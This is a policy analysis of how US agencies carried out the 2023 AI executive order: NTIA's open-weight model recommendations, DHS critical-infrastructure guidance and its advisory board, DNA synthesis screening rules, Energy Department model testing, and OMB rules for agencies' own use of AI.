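The government would first collect evidence by testing models, funding research and, where the law allowed, requiring audits. NTIA wanted the tests to include leading closed models because open models tend to reach the same abilities after a delay, which it called the "policymaking runway". The government would measure this delay and use it to prepare, since a restriction works best if imposed before an ability appears in an open model.

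For each risk, officials would choose indicators, set thresholds and list possible responses. If an indicator crossed its threshold, they would consider acting. To justify action, NTIA said, the marginal risks had to "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits.

An appendix shows how this might work for an AI model that helps someone make a weapon. Officials would ask how much training the person needs, from none to a doctorate, and how hard the materials are to get, from a local shop to a heavily regulated supplier. Each question has four possible answers, which makes 16 combinations. If only people with doctorates could make the weapon, and only from heavily regulated materials, officials would do nothing. If someone with a master's degree could make it from unregulated materials sold by a specialist supplier, they would consider restricting either the models or the materials.

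Restricting models is an option in 11 of the 16 combinations and the only option in two. In those two, people with little or no training could make the weapon even though the materials were already heavily regulated. NTIA meant the grid as an illustration and left experts in each field to set the actual thresholds.

### Did any agency do it?

Agencies did part of what NTIA recommended. None appears to have published a list of risks with thresholds and responses, though some may keep one in secret. NTIA had warned that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks. Its recommendations were not binding, and Trump revoked the order less than six months after they came out.

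Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, has continued testing and has evaluated several Chinese open-weight models, starting with DeepSeek's in 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) comes close to the measurement NTIA wanted. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025, and about as good at cyberattacks as one from February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore roughly six months behind overall and four months behind in cyberattacks.

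NTIA probably deserves little credit for these tests. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* attributes the DeepSeek evaluation to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

NTIA had also asked the government to decide which models needed testing before their developers published the weights. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the administration instead exempted American open-weight models from its voluntary review of new frontier models. The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a developer can fix or withdraw a closed model after release but can't recall published weights.

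### Was NTIA too permissive?

The best argument against NTIA's recommendation to monitor open weights rather than restrict them is that, as NTIA itself acknowledged, evidence of a model's dangers may appear only after people have downloaded it, when it is too late to restrict it. Seger and colleagues (2023) had already warned in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that publishing weights can spread a model's unresolved flaws as well as help malicious users. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) later added that nobody can ensure every copy receives safety updates.

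NTIA's answer was that closed models would give the government some warning, but the government also has to be able to act within that time. The usual comment and waiting periods for a new rule would use up half or all of a four-month warning period, not counting the time it takes to write the rule. Commerce can issue export controls faster, as it did for rented chips in November 2026, but NTIA did not examine in detail whether existing law would let the government restrict weights.

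Restrictions would arguably only have delayed the spread of capable models. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with selected researchers, and they leaked within about a week. Seger and colleagues noted that the estimated cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell from at least $4.6 million in 2020 to about $450,000 in 2022, so determined groups can eventually train their own.

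Supporters of openness mostly liked the report. The Open Technology Institute's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024) praised NTIA for recognising that open models benefit public safety, competition and research. Supporters' best argument is that restrictions would certainly harm researchers and small companies, while the gain in safety is speculative.

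The benefits were also uncertain, especially for competition. NTIA noted that Meta expected to own 350,000 H100 chips by the end of 2024, while leading universities had only hundreds. Releasing weights does not close that gap, and a large company may give a model away to make others depend on its technology. The benefit to research is more convincing because some safety experiments require the weights.

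NTIA was probably right not to recommend restrictions, given the evidence available in July 2024. Its proposal for what should happen next was weaker because it left others to set every threshold.

### Forecasts and events

NTIA assumed that the United States would lead in open models. It wrote that many American open models were better than most closed models from other countries, and it worried that rivals would build on the American ones. By mid-2026 the best open models were Chinese. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. A month later another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 on a test of cyberattack skills.

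The availability of Chinese open models greatly weakens the case for restricting American weights, because users could switch to them. Their popularity also undercuts NTIA's hope that American open models would keep other countries from adopting Chinese alternatives. TechRepublic reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by more than 1,000% during 2025.

The Trump administration responded with more openness. Its AI Action Plan encouraged American developers to release open models but left the decision to them. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of October 2026, the administration had not banned Chinese open-weight models but was using narrower measures, such as limits on what agencies may buy.

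Estimates of how far open models lagged behind closed ones varied. The Center for AI Policy told NTIA in 2024 that the lag was about a year and a half, while Unlearn.AI, a company that uses AI in clinical trials, estimated six months to a year. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, thought that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the lag. CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 suggest that it has shortened.

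A delay of months can still mean a large difference in ability, though. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how far models got in turning a given software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the top American models averaged 76%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Even so, an open model that can write some working attacks is a more serious concern than the phishing that most concerned NTIA in 2024.

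NTIA's findings about particular abilities are therefore out of date, but its method has lasted better. Comparing open models with the alternatives is still sensible, and the *International AI Safety Report* describes broad agreement on this. The runway is also still worth measuring, though it is now more useful for defence than for regulation. NIST published the Kimi K3 results on 23 July 2026, and *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July. The American government had no obvious way to stop a Chinese company from releasing them, but it could warn people to fix their software first.

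## What did Homeland Security do about AI risks to critical infrastructure?

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) collected AI risk assessments from nine federal agencies, including itself, and wrote two sets of advice for the organisations that run power grids, hospitals, banks and other essential services. It did this roughly on schedule. But none of the assessments measured how serious each risk was, and the government seems never to have made any of the advice mandatory.

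### The sixteen sectors

US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Federal policy divides it into 16 sectors: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defence industry, emergency services, energy, financial services, food and agriculture, government facilities, health care, information technology, nuclear power, transport, and water.

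Each critical infrastructure sector has at least one lead agency, such as the Treasury for financial services. DHS leads or shares the lead in several sectors and coordinates the other agencies through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The lead agencies mostly rely on the cooperation of the private companies that run much of this infrastructure.

### The sector assessments

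According to GAO, the lead agencies had until 29 January 2024 to tell DHS how AI might make their sectors more vulnerable to breakdowns, physical attacks and cyberattacks. CISA held a workshop for them in November 2023, then sent them a template and a list of risks to consider.

The assessments are not public, but GAO read them for a review it published in December 2024. GAO confirmed that the agencies had submitted 17, one for each sector and one for elections. The agencies identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI. They reported that their sectors mainly used AI for tasks that were already partly automated. They expected attackers to use it to expand and improve existing methods of attack.

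GAO checked each assessment for six things that federal guidance recommends. None of the 17 fully covered all six.

| What GAO looked for | Assessments that fully covered it | What the others lacked |
|---|---|---|
| An account of the method | 15 | Details such as sources and assumptions |
| Uses of AI in the sector | 17 | Nothing |
| Potential risks, including threats, weaknesses, likelihood and impact | 0 | Likelihood, in all but one assessment |
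| Level of each risk | 0 | A measure combining likelihood and impact |
| Ways to reduce the risks | 16 | One assessment offered none |
| A match between each remedy and the risk it addresses | 0 | Seven did this in part and ten not at all |

The missing level of risk was the most serious gap, because an agency needs it to decide what to fix first. Suppose that each year a faulty AI system has a 10% chance of causing $1 million in damage, and an attack on the system has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 billion. The average yearly cost is $100,000 for the fault and $1 million for the attack. The attack deserves more attention even though it is a hundred times less likely, but an agency could not know that from a list of risks without numbers.

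Much of the blame belongs to DHS, whose template did not ask agencies how likely each risk was, how serious it was, or which remedies addressed it. Most agencies told GAO they had followed that template. They also had only 90 days and little data on how companies were using AI. Any precise probability would have been a guess, but the agencies could have ranked the risks roughly. DHS added percentages and rankings to a new template in August 2024, but GAO found that it still did not fully cover likelihood or level of risk.

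GAO recommended that DHS fill the remaining gaps quickly and share the result with every lead agency. DHS agreed and promised new guidance by 31 March 2025. As of February 2026, GAO still listed the recommendation as open, and DHS had moved its estimated completion date to 31 March 2027. DHS said that a March 2025 executive order had paused work under the government's main memorandum on critical infrastructure while officials reviewed the policy.

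A second round of assessments was due at the end of January 2025, days after Trump revoked the order. It is not publicly known whether any agency submitted one.

### The Treasury's report on banks

Biden requested a public report on AI and cybersecurity for only one sector, finance. The Treasury interviewed 42 financial and technology companies for the report and found that large banks could build their own AI systems, while small banks had to depend on suppliers. Large banks also had more records of past fraud, which they could use to train fraud-detection software.

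The Treasury encouraged banks to share more data on fraud. It also suggested that suppliers describe the data behind their models on a standard label, like the nutrition labels on food. This advice is more specific than most of what DHS wrote, probably because the Treasury had only one industry to consider.

### The April 2024 guidelines

DHS had until 27 April 2024 to build NIST's AI risk framework into safety guidelines for infrastructure operators. It dated its guidelines 26 April. They cover three kinds of risk, which Hogan Lovells' *Security Snippets* summarises:

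- **Attacks using AI.** Criminals or foreign governments use AI to plan, improve or scale up an attack. For example, they might write convincing messages that trick a water company's staff into revealing passwords.
- **Attacks on AI systems.** Someone interferes with an AI system that the operator relies on. An attacker could alter the data going into a system that monitors water quality, so that it misses contamination.
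- **Failures in design or deployment.** The system goes wrong without an attacker. It might give bad advice in a drought because its training data covered only normal years, or staff might trust it too much to notice an error.

The third kind, unintended failure, can cut off customers' water just as a deliberate attack can, but it is easy to neglect in a document about security.

DHS organised its advice around the four functions in NIST's framework, the first of which calls for a culture in which the whole organisation prioritises safety. Operators often buy AI from suppliers, so DHS also advised them to agree with each supplier on who would handle which risks, as Duo reported.

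### The plan to make the guidelines mandatory

Biden intended at least part of the guidelines to become mandatory. He gave his national security adviser and the director of OMB until 22 December 2024, 240 days after the guidelines were completed, to coordinate agencies' work to "develop and take steps" to mandate them "or appropriate portions thereof" (Federal Register, 2023). He only encouraged independent regulators to consider doing the same.

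Agencies seem to have taken no public steps to meet this requirement. None appears to have proposed a rule based on the guidelines, and four days before the deadline GAO still described them as advice that operators "can follow". Officials may have met the requirement privately, since a plan or a meeting could count as a step.

The timing made a binding rule almost impossible. If an agency had proposed one on 22 December and allowed the usual minimum of 30 days for comments, the comment period would have ended after Trump took office.

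The guidelines were also too general to enforce as written. A regulator would find it hard to prove that a company lacked a culture of managing AI risks, so agencies would first have had to turn the advice into specific duties, such as keeping a list of AI systems or being able to run a plant without them. They would also have needed legal authority, which varies between sectors. In October 2023, the month Biden signed the order, the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew a requirement that states check water systems' cybersecurity after several states and water industry groups challenged it in court.

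### The AI Safety and Security Board

The order also required DHS to set up an advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure. DHS announced the board's first 22 members in April 2024. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, IBM and Amazon's cloud division. The heads of Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum were also members. SecurityWeek noted that executives dominated the board, though it also included civil rights advocates and academics such as AI scientist Fei-Fei Li.

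DHS's AI safety board could advise the Secretary of Homeland Security but could not make anyone follow its advice. DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) allowed up to 35 members, who served at the Secretary's pleasure. It also exempted the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires such bodies to announce their meetings and open them to the public. DHS cited the sensitivity of the subject, which is a fair reason to close a discussion of how to sabotage a power grid, but the exemption also means outsiders know little about what the board did. At the board's first meeting, in May 2024, members discussed problems such as the lack of common approaches to deploying AI, according to Biometric Update.

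Critics objected to the board's membership. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the board was full of chief executives from the companies driving the AI boom and had no significant representative of open-source AI. Meta, the best-known American developer of open models, had no seat.

DHS needed these companies because operators depend on their models and data centres. There is little sign that the companies used the board to push the work onto their customers, which was the danger of involving them. Baker McKenzie's table of duties from the board's main product, a framework published that November, lists about 15 for AI developers and about 16 for infrastructure operators. The lack of an open-source member was a more lasting weakness, since several of the developers' duties, such as managing access to a model and monitoring it for unusual activity, do not suit open models.

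### The framework on roles and responsibilities

DHS published the framework on 14 November 2024, nine days after the presidential election. It divides duties among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government, whereas the April guidelines were mainly for operators.

If an electricity company rented an AI model to predict demand and warn of overloads, the company hosting the model would vet its hardware suppliers, control who can enter its data centres and watch for unusual activity. It would also plan backups with the electricity company so that a fault in one data centre does not cut off the forecasts.

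The developer would test the model in normal conditions and in unusual ones, perhaps a heatwave or the sudden loss of several power stations. It would also check the model for abilities that could endanger infrastructure, such as skill at cyberattacks. Alston & Bird add that developers should enable customers to assess risks themselves, so the developer would have to be open about the model's limits.

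The electricity company would decide whether AI suits the task. It would secure its own computers, train its staff and keep a person involved in any decision with serious consequences, such as cutting power to a district. It would also keep a backup system, test the model regularly and share data on its performance.

Universities, charities and other civil society groups would help write standards and suggest infrastructure problems for red teams to test. The government would respond to emergencies, fund research and use laws and regulations to raise standards.

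The framework also sorts harms by scale. A faulty forecast that cut power to one town would be a risk to a single asset. Failures at many electricity companies would be a risk to the sector, and a blackout that also stopped telephones and payments would be a risk across sectors. The highest level covers harm to safety or rights across the country, or significant help with making weapons.

Dividing the work this way makes sense because the electricity company cannot inspect how the model was trained and the developer cannot see the control room. But each group depends on the others to do their part. A small rural electricity company has little power to make a large AI developer answer its questions, and the framework does not give it any more. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

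Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security, relied on the board to spread the framework. He said in Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* that all 23 board members (one more than at the start) supported the framework's practices and that DHS expected them to adopt these in their own organisations. There seems to be no public count of how many did.

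### The end of the board

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked the order, the acting secretary dismissed all members of DHS advisory committees, with the stated aim of stopping the misuse of resources and focusing on national security. In a letter on the website of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), a senator accepted that presidents may choose their own advisers but called dismissing so many without replacements "brash and shortsighted".

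DHS then abolished the board itself from 7 March, according to its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). The board had lasted less than 11 months.

The same notice ended seven other committees, including the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, an important forum where government and companies worked together on cybersecurity. DHS said these committees had fulfilled their purpose, according to *Noem moves to disband current structure for coordinating with critical infrastructure partners* (Friedman, 2025). This is plausible for the AI board, which had produced its framework, but less so for the council, since cooperation on cybersecurity has no natural end. Losing the council probably hurt operators more than losing the board.

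### The vulnerability pilots

The order also directed DHS and the Defense Department to test whether AI could help defenders. Each had until 27 April 2024 to complete a trial of AI tools that find and fix flaws in government software. Defense covered national security systems and DHS covered the rest. Both then had until 26 July to report to the national security adviser on the flaws they had found and fixed.

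In its April progress statement, the White House said that DHS had tried out such tools and that Defense had "made progress" on its trial. The order had required a completed trial. Neither department seems to have published its full report.

CISA, which ran the DHS trial, published a short summary in July. It concluded that AI worked best as a supplement to existing tools. Some AI tools were unpredictable, and analysts sometimes spent a long time learning to use one for very little benefit. The finding was a useful warning to other agencies not to replace tools that worked, but it soon went out of date as AI models became much better at finding flaws.

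### What the department does now

By June 2026 the Trump administration was treating AI's ability to find software flaws as a national security matter. *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance on defending civilian federal computer systems. It also required CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including access to the most capable AI models where appropriate. This could help the small operators that Biden's framework left to protect themselves, although the order depends on available funding.

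Trump put the Treasury, rather than DHS, in charge of a new clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. CISA and the National Security Agency advise it. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that its section on AI models does not authorise mandatory licensing of them.

The 2026 order is narrower than Biden's programme. It deals mainly with cyberattacks and does not cover assessing each sector's risks or AI systems that fail without being attacked. The advice DHS wrote in 2024 covers such failures, and operators can still use it.

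CISA's role in AI policy appears to have shrunk. Its October 2026 strategic plan mentions AI only briefly, according to *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026). A week later, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was missing from public discussions of the administration's new AI task force. Experts warned that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

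*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report from August that called on the government to make AI its own critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency. CISA would then help protect AI models and data centres, as well as the power grids and hospitals that use them.

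## What was done about AI and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons?

The most concrete result was a scheme for screening orders of synthetic DNA. The White House science office set out how DNA suppliers should check their orders and customers, and researchers with federal funding had to buy from suppliers that did so. The requirement took effect in April 2025, and Trump ordered a replacement within days. The stricter new version came out in November 2026. Agencies also produced two reports on weapons risks, and the Energy Department tested AI models largely out of public view. Security reviews of federal data were still due when Trump revoked the order.

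### The Homeland Security report

DHS had until 27 April 2024 to tell the president which types of AI model might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and how to regulate or oversee those models. Its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished a 24-page report in late April, but DHS did not publish it until 21 June, according to MeriTalk. The order required only a report to the president, and FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* attributes the public release to apparent suggestions from presidential advisers.

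DHS concluded that AI could make information about chemical and biological weapons easier to get, though access to a laboratory was still an obstacle (Nextgov, *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats*, 2024). It was also concerned that weaknesses in existing US rules on biological and chemical security, combined with wider use of AI, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely, including accidental ones.

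AI companies handled these risks in different ways, and not all of them had access to weapons experts. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the DHS office, told FedScoop that the companies wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job."

DHS recommended, among other things, that the government and its partners:

- agree on criteria for keeping sensitive biological and chemical data out of public databases that AI could train on
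- write standard test questions for language models, with thresholds for unacceptably dangerous answers
- train model evaluators and red teams on weapons threats, if they pass background checks
- create a standard framework for outsiders to test models before release and for reporting hazards afterwards

DHS's recommendations were not enforceable. Biden had asked for advice on regulation, including possible requirements for safety tests, but DHS mostly proposed guidance, shared standards and further cooperation. It noted that the United States had no overarching legal framework for AI research and development, and suggested that existing laws, such as export controls, could provide some oversight.

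Some later work addressed similar issues, such as the appendix on these weapons in NIST's misuse guidance. In October 2024 the AI Safety Institute also asked the public how to develop and use chemical and biological AI models responsibly. It is unclear whether the DHS report prompted either.

### The National Academies study

The order also required the Defense Department to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private body that advises the government. The department had until 27 February 2024 to sign the contract, and the White House said in March that the department had signed it. At the end of April the Academies were still choosing a committee, whose first meeting was planned for 14 June, according to Stanford HAI.

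The study had to cover how AI could increase or reduce biological risks, and whether training AI on the government's biological data could threaten national security. Biden's lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences reflected a similar concern.

The revocation did not cancel the Academies' contract, and they published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* about two months later, in March 2025. The committee concluded that existing AI tools could help design relatively simple biological molecules but could not design a new virus from scratch, partly because suitable training data did not exist. It also expected AI to help detect outbreaks and develop treatments, and recommended that agencies watch for new data and AI abilities that might change its assessment.

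The assessment soon became dated. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that they had used AI models to design complete genomes for working viruses that infect bacteria. They started from a known virus, and the viruses they made cannot infect people. The work therefore fell short of what the committee had ruled out, but it came much closer than the tools the committee had reviewed.

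### How DNA screening works

Laboratories often buy DNA and RNA, known together as nucleic acids, from companies that make sequences to order. The government first published voluntary advice on screening these orders in 2010 and revised it in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Biden's executive order made the advice a condition of federal research funding.

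The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released the new rules, the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, on 29 April 2024. *6 Key Actions for Compliance* (2025), from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, summarises what the rules ask suppliers to do: screen orders, screen customers, report suspicious orders, keep records, protect their information, and state publicly or to customers and funders that they do all this.

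When a university laboratory orders a gene, the supplier confirms the customer's identity and checks the order for "sequences of concern", which are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds none, it can fill the order. Otherwise, it must also check that the customer has a legitimate use for the sequence, as a vaccine researcher may well have. If the order still looks illegitimate, the supplier reports it to the authorities.

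Checking both the customer and the sequence is sensible. Much legitimate research involves dangerous pathogens, so banning every sequence of concern would stop that research. Checking only the customer's identity would not show what they were buying.

OSTP revised the framework in September 2024. The revision clarified that suppliers should check every customer's identity, not only the identities of those who order sequences of concern. It let suppliers skip the legitimacy check for sequences that technically count as sequences of concern but pose no known risk, which should reduce unnecessary enquiries. It also postponed the date by which researchers had to comply.

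### Enforcement through research funding

Agencies that fund life-science research would require grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. The same condition covered benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. The framework put no direct legal duty on suppliers, so one that refused to screen could stay in business but would lose federally funded customers.

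The requirement was originally to begin on 26 October 2024, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2024), but OSTP's September revision gave researchers until April 2025. A laboratory could comply by finding a supplier's statement on the supplier's website or asking for a copy. Twist Bioscience (2024), a DNA manufacturer, promised in its statement to tell federally funded customers within 72 hours if it stopped following the framework.

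Suppliers vouched for themselves, which was an obvious weakness. Biden had anticipated this and told DHS to find a way to stress-test the suppliers' screening by 26 October 2024. Four days after that deadline, the White House said DHS had developed "an initial framework with principles" for evaluating it. DHS was then supposed to report any results each year to White House officials, not to the public.

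The order directed NIST to work with industry on technical standards. NIST signed a two-year research agreement with the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a nonprofit, in February 2024, more than two months before its deadline.

It is also unclear how many agencies put the funding condition in place. The Biden administration said the agencies had done so, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security cited public documents that confirm it for the National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department. The National Science Foundation and the Departments of Defense and Agriculture also fund such research.

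### Fifteen months of waiting

The revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 did not withdraw the framework. Rutgers University told its researchers that the requirement took effect on 29 April. On 5 May, Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research, which also covered risky experiments on pathogens, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. He gave OSTP until 3 August 2025 to revise or replace the framework. He also wanted ways to enforce it and to extend screening beyond federally funded research.

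Experts disagreed about which rules applied in the meantime. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* describes the funding requirements as "countermanded". The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security noted that Trump's order still called for tying compliance to funding and that the framework was still online. The order better supports the view that the requirements still applied, since telling an office to replace a policy does not itself repeal it. But a university could reasonably have doubted that anyone would enforce rules the president had just ordered OSTP to rewrite.

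The replacement framework came on 5 November 2026, 459 days late. In September 2026, the health department's page on the old version, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, still said an update would follow once the new framework was available.

### The 2026 policy

The new policy fixes the main weakness of the old one by replacing suppliers' own assurances with outside checks. The table draws mainly on *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

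| Feature | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must use approved suppliers | Recipients of federal life-science funding | The same |
| Proof that a supplier complies | Its own signed statement | Certification, which requires a screening tool verified by NIST |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Verified screeners also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |
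| Benchtop synthesizers | Rules on their sale | Machines must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions |
| Start | April 2025 | In stages, with full force in October 2027 |

Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against a whole university, so universities have a strong reason to control what their laboratories buy. However, the deadlines for buying from certified suppliers had not yet arrived in November 2026, according to CITI Program's guide for research institutions, *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

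The policy relies on NIST to write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test the screeners. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, doubted that the agency would have enough time or money, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy applies only to new benchtop machines and merely encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones.

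The largest gap, which the 2024 framework also had, is that privately funded buyers are not covered. Suppliers that sell to both federally and privately funded buyers may screen everyone for convenience, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) had asked for clearer authority from Congress to regulate DNA synthesis outside federally funded research.

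Support for such a law is unusually broad. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter that asked Congress to make screening mandatory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers have a commercial reason to support a mandate, because companies that screen now compete with companies that avoid the cost. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that a legal requirement would protect responsible firms by keeping others out of the American market.

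In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) thinks access to the American market could also lead foreign suppliers to screen, but warns of congressional gridlock and of industry gaining too much influence over the rules. Both houses have bipartisan screening bills. Any that do not pass by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress.

### Testing models at the Energy Department

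The Energy Department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it has staff who know which information is secret. AI companies usually lack such staff and cannot easily judge whether a model's answer about nuclear technology is dangerous. Biden therefore gave the department until 26 July 2024 to plan tools and test facilities ("testbeds") for evaluating AI models, and to carry out the plan as far as its budget allowed. The tools had to cover nuclear, biological and chemical threats, as well as threats to critical infrastructure and energy security. The department also had to develop safeguards against them.

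In October 2024 the White House said the department had "developed and expanded" its testbeds and tools and had already used them to test models for risks to nuclear security. The White House did not name the models or give any results. The word "expanded" suggests that some of the testbeds or tools predated the order, which directed the department to use existing solutions where possible.

The AI developer Anthropic said in August 2025 that it had been working with the department's National Nuclear Security Administration since 2024 to assess nuclear risks from its models, and that the two had built a tool to detect worrying conversations about nuclear technology. This supports the claim that AI models were tested for nuclear risks, but not the claim that the department had working tools for all the other subjects on Biden's list.

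The department has good reason to keep its test questions and results secret, since they could show which models give dangerous answers. It could more safely publish how many models it had tested and which types of threat the tests covered.

### Reviewing federal data before release

Federal agencies publish large amounts of data, and the law encourages them to do so in forms that computers can read. Biden was concerned that some of this data could help people make weapons, either directly or by training an AI model. A dataset that is harmless alone may also become risky when combined with others.

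Section 4.7 of the order required the Chief Data Officer Council, a group of senior data officials from federal agencies, to write guidelines for security reviews by 26 July 2024. The guidelines had to cover data that could aid chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or autonomous cyberattacks, while preserving public access. Agencies then had 180 days to review every dataset in their official inventories and address the most serious weapons risks.

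If the council met its deadline, the reviews were due on 22 January 2025, two days after the revocation. Once the order was revoked, it no longer required agencies to finish them. There is little public evidence about either the guidelines or the reviews. The guidelines were not public at the July deadline, and the White House included neither in its October 2024 list of safety achievements. Agencies may still have completed reviews without announcing them.

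Regardless of the election, the schedule required agencies to decide which biological data to protect before they had the advice Biden had commissioned. He had asked the National Academies to study the risks of training AI on government biological data and to send the study to the chair of the same council, but he set no deadline for it. The study came out about two months after the reviews were due.

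## What rules did agencies get for their own use and purchase of AI?

OMB gave agencies rules in two memoranda. In March 2024 it told them to assess and test any AI that could affect people's rights or safety, and to stop using it if they had not done so by 1 December. That autumn it told them what to put in their contracts with AI suppliers. The Trump administration replaced both memoranda in April 2025 but kept most of the structure. Agencies have largely appointed the officials and published the lists that OMB asked for, but there is much less public evidence that they carried out those assessments and tests.

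### Officials, plans and inventories

*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), OMB memorandum M-24-10, set out the first rules. They applied to AI that agencies built or bought. They also bound independent regulators such as the FTC, which Biden's order had only encouraged to act, because OMB relied partly on two statutes that define "agency" more broadly. The rules did not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies were exempt from the safety checks.

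Each agency had until 27 May 2024 to name a Chief AI Officer. The officer would advise the head of the agency, track its AI uses, promote useful ones and oversee the risks. An existing official could take the job if they had significant expertise in AI.

The 24 major departments and agencies covered by a federal financial management law also had to set up an AI governance board. The deputy secretary or an equivalent official had to chair it, and the full board had to meet at least twice a year. The choice of chair was sensible because a technology officer may lack the power to make a bureau switch off a system it relies on.

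By 24 September, each agency had to publish either a plan for complying with M-24-10 or a statement that it neither used nor expected to use AI covered by the memo. Each agency would then have to publish a new plan or statement every two years until 2036.

Agencies also had to publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. Trump had introduced these lists in his first term, and Congress later required them by law. Starting in 2024, agencies had to mark the uses that affected rights or safety and explain how they were managing the risks. The Defense Department did not have to list its uses individually, but it had to publish totals.

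### Which uses needed safeguards

A use was "rights-impacting" if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that significantly affected someone's civil rights, equal opportunities, or access to important services. It was "safety-impacting" if the output could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure, or valuable government assets.

Agencies could disagree about what these definitions covered, so OMB also listed 14 groups of purposes for each category. The safety list included controlling dams and moving vehicles. The rights list included identifying criminal suspects, screening tenants and deciding who can receive government benefits. Both lists included medical diagnosis. OMB presumed that a use needed safeguards if it controlled or "significantly influenced" the outcome of a listed activity. A Chief AI Officer could overrule the presumption, but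 only with a written risk assessment, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days.

Nine minimum practices applied to both categories, and rights-impacting uses had to meet six more.

### Face recognition as an example

The FBI's 2025 inventory has nine high-impact uses, including face recognition, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. Under M-24-10, face recognition by law enforcement was presumed to be rights-impacting. If investigators wanted to use it to identify someone in a still from a security camera, the Justice Department would have had to:

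1. Classify the use. The department's Chief AI Officer might argue that investigators treat a match only as a lead, so it is not a principal basis for any decision. This would need a risk assessment of that particular system.
2. Write an impact assessment. It would state the expected benefit, perhaps measured by how often a search finds the right person, along with the risks and the origin and quality of the photos. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the department should not use the software.
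3. Test the software in realistic conditions, which here means blurred stills rather than passport photos. If the supplier kept its code secret, the department could run searches and check the results.
4. Compare the software's accuracy across demographic groups and reduce harmful differences. If it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it would have to stop using the software for decisions.
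5. Consult affected communities. It would not have to ask the suspect, but it might ask civil society groups.
6. Have someone who did not help develop the system review the assessment and the test results.
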